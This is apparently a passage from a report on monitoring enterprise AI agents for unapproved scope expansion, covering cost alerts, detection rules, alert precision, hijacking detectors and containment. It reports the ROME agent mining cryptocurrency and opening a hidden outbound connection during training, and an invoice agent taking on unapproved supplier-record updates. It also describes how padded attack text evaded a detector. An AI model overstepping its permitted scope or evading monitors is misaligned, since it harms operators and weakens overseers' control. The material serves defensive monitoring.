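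The invoice agent costs $200 a month, or $9.09 a day over 22 working days. If the daily cost has a standard deviation of $2, the warning level is $13.09 and the critical level is $15.09. After the expansion, the average daily cost is $13.64, which is enough for a warning. If ten such agents share a key and their costs vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is $2 × √10, or $6.32. The warning level is then $103.56, but the same expansion in one agent raises the average daily total only from $90.91 to $95.45.

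AWS adds separate detectors for failures that are typical of agents, with these starting thresholds:

| What the detector watches | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Tokens used in a reasoning loop | 5 times the session average |
| Tool calls in a "tool invocation storm" | 3 times the baseline rate |
| Growth of stored memory | 2 times per hour |
| Cost of a workflow with several agents | 2 times the historical average |

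These multipliers detect malfunctions better than scope expansion. Suppose the invoice agent gets stuck on one invoice, and each call uses 600 more tokens than the last. It passes five times the session average on the 25th call, after spending about $1.06. The agent that maintains supplier records uses 1.5 times as many tokens per invoice as before and makes 1.2 times as many tool calls, so it stays below both thresholds indefinitely.

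As a backstop, AWS recommends its billing tool, Cost Anomaly Detection, with a monitor for each agent's tag. Since November 2025, the tool has compared rolling 24-hour windows with the same hours on previous days, instead of comparing an unfinished day with complete ones (AWS, 2025). However, it still relies on billing data that AWS says can be up to 24 hours late. In that time, an invoice agent stuck in a loop could make 86,400 calls at its limit of 60 a minute. Even at 4,000 tokens each, the calls would cost $1,728, more than eight months of normal spending.

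AWS says that Cost Anomaly Detection does not monitor third-party models on Bedrock that customers buy through AWS Marketplace, including Anthropic's Claude models. The tool would therefore not alert a company whose agent runs on Claude through Bedrock if its model bill rose. AWS directs these customers to AWS Budgets, which can compare the charges with a fixed amount.

AWS recommends writing investigation instructions for each type of alert and sending problems caused by an agent to the team that develops it. It suggests changes to prompts, stored tool results and memory policies as remedies. These would lower the cost of an unapproved task without stopping it, so a company should add a comparison with the inventory record to the instructions.

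### When the thresholds mislead

Many suppliers send invoices at the end of the month. If 200 of the 1,000 invoices arrive on the last working day, the agent costs $40 that day, far above the critical level. AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection* explains that the software looks for hourly, daily and weekly patterns and trains on up to two weeks of data. A two-week window contains at most one month-end, so the software cannot learn that the peak recurs each month, even if four weeks of data are collected first.

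Customers can exclude unusual periods from the training data. This stops a peak from widening the normal range, but the next month-end will still set off the alarm. Cost per invoice is a better measure because it stays at $0.20 however many invoices arrive. The billing tool can account for monthly patterns.

Another problem is that a few very expensive tasks can set off false alerts. Liu and Li report that repeated runs of the same task occasionally cost far more when the agent explores a different path or has to repair an error. Suppose 98% of invoices cost $0.15 and the other 2% cost $2.65. The average is still $0.20, but the standard deviation is $0.35, so the critical level is $1.25. At 1,000 invoices a month, ordinary difficult invoices would set off about 20 critical alerts. If costs followed a normal distribution, there would be one or two.

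The same scatter can hide a real change. If the cost of a typical invoice doubled from $0.15 to $0.30, it would still be well below the warning level of $0.90. The median, the middle value when invoices are sorted by cost, would double and make the change clear.

New agents have no history to compare with. AWS says the billing tool needs at least ten days of usage data before it can detect an anomaly. A baseline from a trial with a few simple invoices would also make normal work look excessive. Until there is enough data, the company can set a fixed monthly budget based on the expected load in the inventory record. For 1,000 invoices at ten calls each, a budget of $250 would allow for some variation.

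A fixed budget is useful for older agents too. According to AWS, CloudWatch adapts to slow, long-term trends, so it can miss gradual expansion, as any learning baseline can. AWS recommends the billing tool for catching gradual increases, but that tool can also allow for "natural growth", so it might not report them.

### Overruns caused by faults

Khan's *Token Budgets* catalogues cases in which agents spent more than their users intended. Khan started with agent software on GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars, a rough sign of popularity, and kept the 21 projects that either offered a budget or token limit or had an issue whose title reported a cost overrun. Khan then searched those projects' issues for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway".

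Of 167 candidate entries, 110 remained. In 63, a user reported an actual overrun, which Khan treats as confirmed. Another 28 are admissions by developers that a spending control was missing or broken, 14 are requests for such a control, and five are borderline. The largest reported loss was about $2,150. One user of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, spent $235 in four days because of a loop in the step that condenses long conversations.

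Khan sorted all 110 entries by mechanism:

| Mechanism | Entries |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Costs that users could not see properly | 22 |
| Growing context | 13 |
| Growing storage | 13 |
| No built-in spending limit | 12 |
| Work delegated to several agents at once | 11 |
| Settings lost on the way to the model provider | 6 |
| Images and other media that inflate the cost | 6 |

These counts include requests and admissions, so they do not mean that retry loops caused 27 of the 63 confirmed overruns. The categories are also uncertain. A second person assigned the entries independently, and agreement was only moderate (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.44, where 1 is perfect).

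The catalogue does not show how often agents overspend, because Khan chose projects partly for their cost problems and nobody counted the agents or runs that stayed within budget. Khan also checked 20 popular projects chosen without cost-related search terms and found possible cases in 12. This shows that the problem is not confined to the original sample, but a single report is enough to count a project with thousands of users as affected.

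*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches an agent's source code for loops that can repeat model calls or other costly steps without an effective limit, so that they can be found before they add to a bill. The researchers ran it on 6,549 publicly available agent projects. It reported 74 loops, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects, about 0.7% of the total. Of the 68 confirmed loops, 65 could run up the API bill.

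One confirmed case was a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. When the model returns an empty answer, the code adds the request "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again. The code doesn't limit the number of retries, and each one makes the conversation longer.

Hou and colleagues found possible loops by reading code and did not observe any bills, so a company cannot use the 0.7% to predict how often its agents will loop. A comparison with other tools on 264 of the projects turned up seven more possible loops that the program had missed. The program also covers only Python code written with eight common frameworks.

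Both studies searched for faults, so they cannot show what share of overruns comes from wider scope. Users report bugs on GitHub, but a company whose agent had taken on unapproved work would have little reason to report it there. The studies do show that overruns have many causes within an agent's approved scope. Retries are a prominent one, and retry loops without a limit were the most common pattern in Hou and colleagues' sample, accounting for 17 of the 68 cases.

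A loop can be hard to distinguish from scope expansion because both raise model calls per task and tokens per call. Comparing the cost of individual tasks helps. If the invoice agent got stuck on a single invoice for 257 calls, that invoice alone would cost about $100. Maintaining supplier records also adds $100, but spread across 1,000 invoices at ten cents each. A list of the month's most expensive tasks would therefore reveal the loop.

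A budget cap can fail if several agents draw on it at the same time, because each may check the remaining amount before the others have recorded their spending. Khan tested a counter with this flaw, and spending exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. Spending never exceeded the cap when the counter made the agents take turns.

### The ROME agent

Alibaba's ROME agent used computing power for something nobody had asked for. This happened during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. The agent was not yet deployed, so the closest equivalent to an approved scope was its task instructions and the limits of its isolated environment.

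According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on the AI agent ROME, the agent did two things its tasks did not require. It diverted graphics processors (GPUs) from training to cryptocurrency mining, and it opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have let someone control the machine remotely.

The report mentions "inflating operational costs" as one consequence of the mining, but the first warning came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, not from costs. The firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. When the violations recurred over several training runs, the team compared the firewall's timestamps with records of the agent's actions. The suspicious traffic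 coincided with episodes in which the agent had called tools and run code.

*Let It Flow* does not report how much computing the mining used or what it cost, so it is unclear whether a billing alert would have detected it. The team had already reserved the GPUs for training. If mining took over part of that capacity, the bill could have stayed the same while training slowed down. Useful work per GPU-hour might have been a better measure than spending.

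Mining would also add little to the model bill, because an agent needs only a few model calls to start a program that then runs without using any tokens. If a deployed agent rented a cloud machine for $3 an hour and left it on for 30 days, it would cost $2,160, all of it under computing. A company that watches only tokens would miss this, which is a good reason to track each part of the cost formula separately.

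### Expansion that costs little or nothing

Some of the most harmful actions are among the cheapest. Liu and Li note that reading and writing can use the same number of tokens although their risks differ, and that low token use does not limit the risk. Suppose the invoice agent's purchasing tool already accepts supplier updates, so the platform does not need to describe a new tool. An update at the end of an invoice takes an eleventh model call, which uses 7,300 tokens and costs less than four cents. A hundred updates would add $3.65, or 1.8% of the monthly bill, and any one of them could redirect a payment.

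A new kind of task can even lower the average cost per task. In the earlier example with 500 travel claims, each claim takes three calls and a total of 5,700 tokens. The claims add $14.25, which raises the bill by about 7% but lowers the average cost per task from 20 cents to just over 14.

An unapproved shortcut can also reduce the bill. For example, the agent might normally read five messages and four purchase orders before drafting a payment, then start reading one supplier contract instead of the four orders. If the documents are of similar length, an invoice now takes seven calls and costs about 11 cents instead of 20. CloudWatch can raise an alarm when a value falls below the normal range, but a company worried about overspending may never turn that alarm on. The person who receives the bill may assume that the agent has become more efficient.

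The cost may also fall on somebody else, for example when an agent searches another organisation's website. If the company pays a flat subscription, its bill is the same whatever the agent does, so the owner needs usage figures from the platform instead.

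## How far an alert can be trusted

A higher bill is only a soft signal for the invoice agent, because the agent's record sets no spending limit. A call that updates a supplier's bank details is a hard signal, because the record does not allow it. In *Spec*, this distinction determines how quickly a company should act and whether a person has to look first.

### Six detection rules

| Rule | Trigger | Signal | Response |
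|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | The agent uses a connector or tool that is not on its approved list | Hard | Block if possible, escalate, open a ticket |
| D2 | The agent accesses data outside its approved sources | Hard | Alert, open a ticket, block if appropriate |
| D3 | The log shows a prohibited sensitivity label, or a policy that blocked or restricted access | Hard | Escalate |
| D4 | Activity exceeds a threshold, such as three times the weekly median | Soft | Slow the agent down and ask the owner to review |
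| D5 | Policy blocks become more frequent from week to week | Soft | Review prompts, data sources and controls |
| D6 | A new agent version appears in the log without an approved change | Hard | Escalate, and disable the agent if appropriate |

For D1 to D3, *Spec* allows 15 to 30 minutes for a first assessment. The alert should include an excerpt from the audit log, the matching decision-log entry and the part of the approved scope that the agent exceeded. Most companies may take longer. In a survey cited by the Cloud Security Alliance, 58% of organisations said detection and response take five hours or longer, although that covers more work than a first assessment.

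The 100 updates to supplier records would trigger D1, because the record allows the agent only to read purchase orders in that system. They would also trigger D2, because supplier records are not an approved data source. D4 would not fire, since 12,000 calls are only 1.2 times the usual number. D6 would apply if the platform issued a new version number when someone edited the agent's instructions.

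None of the six rules would detect the administrator's change to the agent's permissions before the agent used them. *Spec* collects group memberships as an input, but no rule checks for changes in them, and no rule covers cost.

D3 is less reliable than its "hard" label suggests. It rightly includes blocked attempts, but a badly configured policy can block actions the record allows. For example, if a policy stopped the invoice agent from opening an ordinary purchase order, D3 would report a hard signal even though the agent was in scope.

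For soft signals, *Spec* requires human review before stronger enforcement. Its D4 response includes slowing the agent down, which could delay payments in a busy December if the threshold is too low.

### Why a hard signal can be wrong

A hard signal is a mismatch between a log entry and a line in the inventory record. If either is wrong, the alert can be wrong too.

The GitHub account behind FSI-AgentGov also publishes the Scope Drift Monitor, a program that compares agents' activity with lists of approved connectors, sites, tables and APIs. Its *Troubleshooting Guide* shows that small setup errors can produce false reports. If someone enters an approved connector as `"SharePoint"` instead of `["SharePoint"]`, the program cannot read the list, treats it as empty and reports every connector the agent uses as a violation. If the agent's identifier in the record does not match the one in the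 log, the program reports that the agent has no baseline.

An absence of alerts can be equally misleading. It may mean that the agent stayed in scope, or that auditing is off, the connection to the audit service is inactive or the search covers the wrong period. *Spec* therefore requires tests in which someone tries to use a prohibited connector, site or label and checks that the attempt is blocked or triggers an alert.

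The lists may also lack necessary detail. According to *Baseline Configuration*, another of the program's guides, they name connectors and tables but not the permitted operations. If the invoice agent were approved only to read the supplier table, the lists would not show that updating the table was forbidden.

The program can also generate an agent's approved lists from its recent activity, such as the past seven days. The guide recommends that someone review the lists first, but the program puts them into effect immediately. If the invoice agent read supplier contracts that week, the contracts would become approved data. If the week contained no month-end work, the program would later flag ordinary month-end activity as a violation. Monitoring also pauses while a baseline has the status "Under Review", so a company that takes two weeks to examine a suspicious agent could miss further expansion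 during that time.

Even with accurate lists, many alerts may have an acceptable explanation. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, examined 115 million network alerts that a US supercomputing centre received between 2018 and 2022. The centre received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day and had a security team of nine. Only 0.01% of the alerts were connected with successful attacks. Another 49% were "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly matched an event with a legitimate business reason. Four of the 11 successful attacks in that period could not be detected from the alerts.

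These figures come from one centre with an unusually open network, so they can't be used to predict how many alerts a company's agents will produce. But scope monitoring has a close equivalent of the benign trigger. If the finance director approves access to supplier records and nobody updates the inventory, every alert about those records will be accurate without revealing an unapproved task.

Microsoft distinguishes between these cases in its software for detecting risky agents. The software looks for signs such as unfamiliar resources, a spike in sign-ins or failed access attempts. An administrator can mark an agent as safe, so that similar activity isn't flagged again. For a "benign true positive", the administrator can dismiss the current risk but keep similar alerts active. A company should count the two kinds of alert separately. If it treats them all as false alarms, it may loosen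 a good rule when it should have updated the record.

Leaving the record out of date also causes problems. *Intent Drift in the Age of Agentic AI*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, warns that misaligned controls generate noise that staff learn to dismiss.

### From detection rate to precision

Soft signals need a different assessment, because an in-scope agent can trigger them even when every record is right. Their precision, the share of alerts that turn out to be true, depends on three quantities:

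- *π*, the share of agents that have expanded their scope;
- *d*, the detection rate, or the share of those agents that the test flags;
- *f*, the false-alarm rate, or the share of all other agents that the test flags.

Among *N* agents, the test produces *Nπd* true alerts and *N*(1 − *π*)*f* false ones. Dividing the true alerts by the total gives

precision = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

Suppose a company has 500 agents, 10 of which have expanded their scope. A test flags 80% of these and 5% of the other 490. On average it produces 8 true alerts and 24.5 false ones, so its precision, the share of alerts that are true, is 8 / 32.5, or about 25%, even though it classifies 94.7% of all agents correctly.

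The 490 agents in scope far outnumber the 10 that have expanded, so even a small false-alarm rate produces most of the alerts. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate therefore limits how well intrusion detection can work. Here, detecting every expanded agent would raise precision to only 29%. Halving the false-alarm rate instead would raise it to 40%.

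The same test can look very different in another company:

| Agents that have expanded, out of 500 | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 24.95 | 3% |
| 10 | 8 | 24.5 | 25% |
| 50 | 40 | 22.5 | 64% |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% |

Surveys do not measure *π*, because they count organisations with at least one incident rather than agents. A company can estimate *π* by checking a random sample of agents by hand, but a small sample leaves a wide range. If one of 50 agents has expanded its scope, the estimate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 10.6%. Over that range, the test's precision runs from below 1% to about 66%.

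Repeating the test produces more false alarms. At 24.5 a month, the company would get 294 a year. If the monthly results were independent, an agent that never left its scope would have a 46% chance of at least one alert in that year.

Precision also falls when the company acts on the alerts. Suppose it corrects the eight expansions found in the first month and no new ones occur. Two remain. If the test again has an 80% chance of detecting each, the company can expect 1.6 true alerts and 24.9 false ones in the second month. Precision is then 6%, although the test is as good as before.

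*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that include a waiting time. Waiting for more evidence makes sense when the invoice agent's bill rises by a tenth, but it is a poor response to a changed bank account number, which could misdirect the next payment.

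### Requiring a second signal

A company can reduce false alarms by acting only when two signals agree. Suppose a second test flags 60% of agents that have expanded and 10% of the others. If its result is independent of the first test's result within each of these two groups, the probabilities multiply:

- true alerts: 10 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 4.8;
- false alerts: 490 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 2.45.

The combined test raises precision to 66% but misses 5.2 of the 10 agents that have expanded. When an alert takes little effort to check, for example by asking an owner about a new connector, it may be better to accept more false alarms and miss fewer cases.

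*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* uses the same calculation for two medical tests. It notes that researchers commonly assume the results are independent because this simplifies the mathematics, though real results may be correlated. The results may also occur at different times. A patient's antibodies can take weeks to develop, by which time a test for the virus may be negative. Similarly, a new connector can appear in the agent's log weeks before its cost appears on a monthly bill. A rule that required both signals on the same day would miss the connector.

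A veterinary study, *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, gives a formula for tests that are not independent. Applied here, the rate at which both signals wrongly flag the same agent is

*f*₁₂ = *f*₁*f*₂ + *c*,

where *c* is the covariance, a measure of how much more often the two false alarms coincide than independence would predict. Suppose the second signal accompanies half of the first signal's false alarms. The joint rate is then 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 instead of 0.005, so *c* is 0.02. This produces 12.25 false alerts among 490 agents. If the number of true alerts stays at 4.8, precision falls to 28%.

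*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* expresses the dependence between the tests as a correlation called the phi coefficient. Here, a correlation of only about 0.31 removes nearly all the benefit of the second test.

| Rule for raising an alert | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal alone | 8 | 24.5 | 25% |
| Both signals, independent | 4.8 | 2.45 | 66% |
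| Both signals, second accompanies half of the false alarms | 4.8 | 12.25 | 28% |
| Either signal, independent | 9.2 | 71.05 | 11% |

The second signal improves precision only if it appears with true alerts more often than with false ones. In this example it appears with 60% of the true alerts. If it also appeared with 60% of the false ones, precision would stay at the 25% the company gets with one test, and the company would miss more expansions.

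### How one busy month moves three signals

An agent's calls, the systems it uses and its costs often change together. Suppose the invoice agent receives 1,500 invoices in December instead of 1,000, so its calls and model bill rise by half. Some suppliers are settling old accounts, so the agent also fetches purchase orders from an archive server it has not used before. The approval covers those orders wherever the purchasing system stores them, so the agent is still within its scope.

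A monitor could report unusual call volume, a new system and an unexpected cost, all caused by the extra invoices. An owner who treated these as three independent pieces of evidence would be badly misled.

Dividing the calls and costs by the number of invoices removes much of the common cause. The agent still makes ten calls per invoice at a cost of 20 cents. Only the archive server needs an explanation, and the purchasing system's administrator can supply it.

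Calls and costs would still be linked after this adjustment, because each additional step usually requires another model call. A call alarm and a cost alarm therefore often measure the same event. A record from the supplier database adds more information because a different system produces it, but it cannot show whether anyone approved the access.

### What tests of hijacking detectors show

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, an October 2026 study by Mahmoud Abbasi, Juan M. Núñez V. and Amin Shahraki, measured how much precision depends on the test conditions. The researchers first audited eleven evaluations of software that looks for hijacked or abnormal agents in records of their activity. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, depending on the evaluation. No evaluation varied that share, and six did not test the detector on data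 from a second source.

The researchers then ran their own tests on two collections of agent sessions. AgentDrift contains 12,536 artificial sessions, which a language model generated for email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. They also used AgentDojo's recorded runs of five commercial models, including 2,294 hijacked sessions and 392 ordinary ones.

One detector combined the number of times an agent used each tool with ten features of its behaviour, such as session length and the share of calls that write. On AgentDrift, it had an AUROC of 0.879, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers set its alert threshold to flag 80% of the attacked sessions in the training data. In the test, it flagged 77.1% of attacked sessions and 19.2% of sessions that were not attacked.

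If 2% of sessions were attacked, this detector would have a precision of 0.076. In 1,000 sessions, it would flag about 15 of the 20 attacked ones and 188 of the 980 others, which is 12.2 false alerts for each true one.

The result also depended on which harmless sessions the test included. The detector wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are hard to tell apart from attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, precision was 0.117 with only ordinary sessions and 0.039 with only hard negatives. A false-alarm rate measured in a quiet October may likewise underestimate the rate in December.

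#### Unfamiliar tools

Abbasi and colleagues then hid the names of some tools during testing, so the detectors treated those tools as unknown. The table shows the AUROC of three detectors at the two extremes.

| Detector | All tools familiar | No tools familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that reads the sequence of tools and the behavioural features | 0.936 | 0.674 |
| Tool counts and behavioural features | 0.879 | 0.787 |
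| Behavioural features only | 0.830 | 0.830 |

The best detector became the worst as more of the calls used unfamiliar tools, and the ranking began to change when about half of them did. When none of the tools were familiar, the neural network also flagged 73.7% of the sessions without an attack, up from 4.5%.

The reversal came mainly from inputs that were absent from the detectors' training data. The network represents every unknown tool with the same marker, but the training sessions contained no unknown tools, so it had not learned how to interpret the marker. When the researchers randomly replaced a fifth of the tool names with this marker during training, the network scored 0.943 with familiar tools and 0.794 without them. Its false-alarm rate stayed between 5% and 7%.

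#### A second benchmark

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift ranked AgentDojo sessions better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.473 and 0.520. The same types of detector reached 0.741 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself, so its attacks were detectable.

Superficial clues may explain part of the failure. In AgentDrift, the text "2026" appeared in 74.2% of ordinary training sessions but only 4.6% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases from the attacks appeared in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no ordinary ones. A detector can score almost perfectly by learning such clues, but they are useless outside that dataset.

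AlignmentCheck, which needed no training on either collection, did better. It uses a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. With the open model Llama 3.3 70B, it had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo, but its standard decision rule flagged 17.3% of ordinary sessions, so its precision would be 0.096 at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, precision at the same attack rate would be 0.320 on AgentDojo (95% interval 0.203 to 0.591) but only 0.054 on AgentDrift.

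The study covers only one pair of benchmarks, in one direction. Most of its detectors are simple models built by the researchers, not the products or published systems they audited. The reversal with unfamiliar tools is uncertain outside AgentDrift, because a similar test on AgentDojo did not consistently reproduce it.

#### What applies to scope expansion

The precision formula applies to any rare event, so a company can't predict how many of its alerts will be true from a vendor's high AUROC alone. It also needs the false-alarm rate on its own agents. The unfamiliar-tools result also matters, because a new connector brings tools that were not in a trained detector's training data. Checking against the approved list avoids that problem.

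The 0.076 is not a suitable estimate for scope expansion because it concerns individual sessions. An attack may affect only one session, whereas an unapproved connector can stay in use for months, giving a monitor many chances to detect it. An attacker may also try to avoid detection. When 1,200 characters were added to the text that carried the attack, the combined detector found only 3.3% of hijacked sessions, down from 77.1%. An employee who connects a convenient tool usually has no reason to disguise it.

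AlignmentCheck's question would also need rewording. If an employee asks the invoice agent to process a travel claim and it does so, it is pursuing the user's goal but has left its approved scope. The monitor should compare the action with both the request and the inventory record.

### Watching several measures together

*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) proposes Adaptive Multi-Dimensional Monitoring (AMDM), a three-stage method that accounts for dependence between measures.

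First, it puts measures with different units on the same scale. For each measure *m*, it computes

*z* = (*m* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *μ* and *σ* are the recent average and standard deviation. A value of 2 means that the measure is two standard deviations above its recent average.

AMDM then combines these values into five scores: capability and efficiency, robustness, safety, human interaction, and economic impact. It compares each score *S* with a moving reference value *θ*:

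*θ*(*t*) = *λS*(*t*) + (1 − *λ*)*θ*(*t* − 1).

With the default *λ* of 0.25, the reference moves a quarter of the way towards the current score at each step. AMDM raises an alert if the gap between them exceeds a chosen number of standard deviations.

The last stage looks for unusual combinations, using the Mahalanobis distance. For two standardised measures with correlation *ρ*, the squared distance is

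*D*² = (*z*₁² − 2*ρz*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − *ρ*²).

Suppose the invoice agent's calls and costs have a correlation of 0.9. In a busy month, both are two standard deviations above average, and the squared Mahalanobis distance, *D*², is 4.2. If cost rises by the same amount while calls stay at their average, *D*² is 21.1. A threshold of 9.2 would produce about 1% false alarms for two normally distributed measures, and only the rise in cost alone would trigger an alert.

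Analyzing related measures together is better than counting separate alarms. However, it detects unusual combinations, many of which are harmless. For example, a price increase would raise cost without changing the number of calls.

Shukla tested AMDM on simulated records of agents doing software modernisation, data-quality checks and credit-risk memos. The records contained more than ten measures and four kinds of artificial anomaly: drift from the agent's goal, safety violations, negative user feedback, and sudden cost increases. Each experiment ran ten times. For goal drift, the results were:

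| Method | Average time to detection | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 12.3 seconds | 4.5% |
| Moving thresholds only | 9.8 seconds | 2.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance only | 10.1 seconds | 3.1% |
| AMDM | 5.6 seconds | 0.9% |

AMDM's false-positive rate rose to 7.5% when it was set to detect 95% of all anomalies, compared with 18.6% for fixed thresholds at the same detection rate. If 2% of cases were anomalies, about four in five of AMDM's alerts would be false (a precision of about 21%), compared with about nine in ten for fixed thresholds (about 9%).

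The evidence is also limited. Shukla wrote the simulations and designed the anomalies in them. The evaluation also included 8,400 events from a real workplace assistant, in which two people labelled the anomalies, but the paper gives no separate results for these events. Some figures are inconsistent. In the text, AMDM is 2.3 to 3.9 seconds faster than fixed thresholds across anomaly types, but in the table the difference for goal drift is 6.7 seconds.

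Detection within seconds could matter if an agent is about to change a bank account number, but it matters much less for a connector that has been in use for weeks. The moving reference is a weakness in the second case. After a sudden, permanent change, a reference with *λ* = 0.25 absorbs about 90% of the difference in eight steps. If the company checks once a day, the score's alarm could stop after little more than a week while the agent continues the unapproved work. An alert should stay open until someone has explained it, even if the measurement returns to normal.

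### Telling the causes apart

The pattern across calls, systems and cost can narrow down the cause of an alert. The entries below describe what usually happens.

| Cause | Calls | Systems | Cost | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope expansion | New types, a different mix or a new order; sometimes no visible change | New ones may appear | Cost per task may rise, fall or barely change | The inventory record and any later approvals |
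| Workload growth | More of the same types; calls per task stay steady | Usually the same | Total rises; cost per task stays steady | The number and kind of tasks |
| Price change | No change | No change | Changes while token use stays the same | The provider's prices |
| Model update | Type, order or number per task may change from one date | Usually the same | Tokens per task or price may change | The model version and the date of the update |
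| Faulty loop | The same calls repeat, or only model calls increase | Usually the same | A few tasks become very expensive | The most expensive tasks |
| Hijacking | A few sessions may contain unusual calls | An outside address may appear | Often little change | What the agent read before the unusual action |
| Approved but unrecorded change | The same as scope expansion | The same as scope expansion | The same as scope expansion | The date and limits of the approval |

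Hijacking is the hardest to recognise from totals. Volume is a weak signal even within single sessions. Abbasi and colleagues found that session length alone separated hijacked from ordinary runs in the AgentDojo data with an AUROC of only 0.675.

Suppose Ruth Keller, the invoice agent's owner, receives an alert after the month with 12,000 calls and a $300 bill. The number of invoices and the price per token have not changed, so neither explains the alert.

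The extra cost is spread across all the invoices, so a loop is unlikely, and the model is still version 1, so a model change doesn't explain it. The remaining possible causes are scope expansion, a hijacking or an approved change that nobody recorded.

The supplier reads and updates are spread over the whole month and began after the changes to the account's group and the agent's instructions. This makes a hijacking unlikely, because the new instruction came from an employee rather than from a supplier's document. Keller should still confirm who made the edit, since an attacker with a stolen password could have made it.

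The three signals cannot distinguish between the two remaining causes. Keller has to ask the finance director whether anyone with authority approved the work on supplier records before it began, and whether that approval covered updates as well as reads.

The diagnosis becomes harder if two causes coincide. If the supplier work begins in December, when 1,500 invoices arrive, the agent makes 18,000 calls and the bill reaches $450. The busy season explains only part of the increase, because 50% more invoices would raise the bill only to $300. The other $150 comes from the rise in cost per invoice from 20 to 30 cents. Keller could easily attribute the whole increase to the busy season, but the 150 updates to supplier records expected at that volume would still be hard signals.

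## Re-confirming the inventory record

Suppose the alert reaches Ruth Keller on 1 October 2026, and the finance director tells her that nobody approved the agent's work on supplier records. The agent has therefore expanded its scope. The company has to decide how much of the new work to keep, then correct the inventory record and re-confirm it. In re-confirmation, also called re-attestation, an accountable person makes a dated statement, based on evidence, that the record is correct and the agent is still needed.

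Editing the record should come late in this process. The agent can still change bank details, and some of the evidence may disappear if someone restarts it.

### Containing the agent without losing evidence

AWS recommends containing an agent in a fixed order:

1. Copy the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations to storage.
2. Revoke its credentials by attaching a policy that denies every request. The agent's role stays in place for investigators to examine.
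3. Notify the workflows that depend on the agent, so that they switch to a safe fallback.

Stopping the agent first could lose its memory and unfinished work, and anyone could restart it with the same permissions if its credentials had not been revoked.

Copying first leaves the agent running a little longer. At its limit of 60 calls a minute, the invoice agent could make 120 more calls during a two-minute copy. If those calls could change bank details, it is safer to first remove the agent's permission to update suppliers, which leaves its memory intact, and then make the copy. The company should also export the old versions of the agent's instructions, the history of its group memberships and the supplier database's log before they expire.

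The agent processes about 45 invoices a working day, so stopping it completely for five days would leave 227 invoices for the staff. At ten minutes each and $40 an hour, that is about $1,500 of work, before any late-payment charges. If a misdirected payment would cost $5,000, a full stop is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of one by at least 30 percentage points. Removing the update permission prevents further changes to bank details and costs almost nothing, because no approved task needs it. A full stop makes more sense if the company suspects a stolen password or cannot tell what else the agent is doing.

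AWS suggests automatic containment when an anomaly passes a severity threshold. If a company applied this to a soft signal with 25% precision, it would stop three agents that were in scope for every one that was out of scope. Automatic stops are easier to justify when a hard signal detects behavior that could cause serious harm.

How an agent is contained also determines what else stops working. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents their own identities, which administrators create from shared templates called blueprints. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes disabling either an identity or a blueprint during an investigation. Microsoft says disabling a blueprint instantly blocks all of its agents, so disabling one because of a single agent could stop dozens. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, notes that a global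 block can also break related agents in other organisations.

A block can also be too narrow. Microsoft's Conditional Access, which controls who may sign in and under what conditions, does not apply rules aimed at an agent's identity when the agent acts on behalf of a user. A company that relied on such a rule to block an agent could leave it running with its users' permissions.

Restarting an agent should be harder than stopping it. AWS recommends that more than one person authorise the restart, and that companies test the whole containment procedure every quarter. In Microsoft's system, an agent's business sponsor can disable it, but only an owner or administrator can re-enable it.

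In the invoice example, Jan Peeters exports the logs on 1 October and removes the agent's account from the group that maintains supplier records. He marks the agent as "restricted", a status that the *Handbook for Agent Registry and Inventory Operations* recommends when an agent's capabilities are temporarily narrowed. The agent continues to match invoices. Meanwhile, the accounts staff hold payments to every supplier whose details the agent changed and confirm each bank account by calling a phone number that was on file before the change.

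### When and why the change began

The supplier database's log shows the agent's first read on 1 September. Keller should still search the earlier months, because an alert gives the date when activity was first detected, and the activity may have started earlier. She then looks for changes to the agent just before the first read. An administrator added its account to the group on 31 August, after a request for "supplier look-ups", and a clerk edited the agent's instructions the next morning.

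*Control 1.2 — Verification & Testing Playbook (Registration Plane Integrity)* gives a procedure for permissions that have changed since the last confirmation. The reviewer identifies who made the change and asks whether anyone authorised it. If so, the reviewer creates the missing confirmation. If not, the company revokes the permission and treats the change as an incident. This procedure distinguishes real approvals that were recorded late from approvals invented after the fact.

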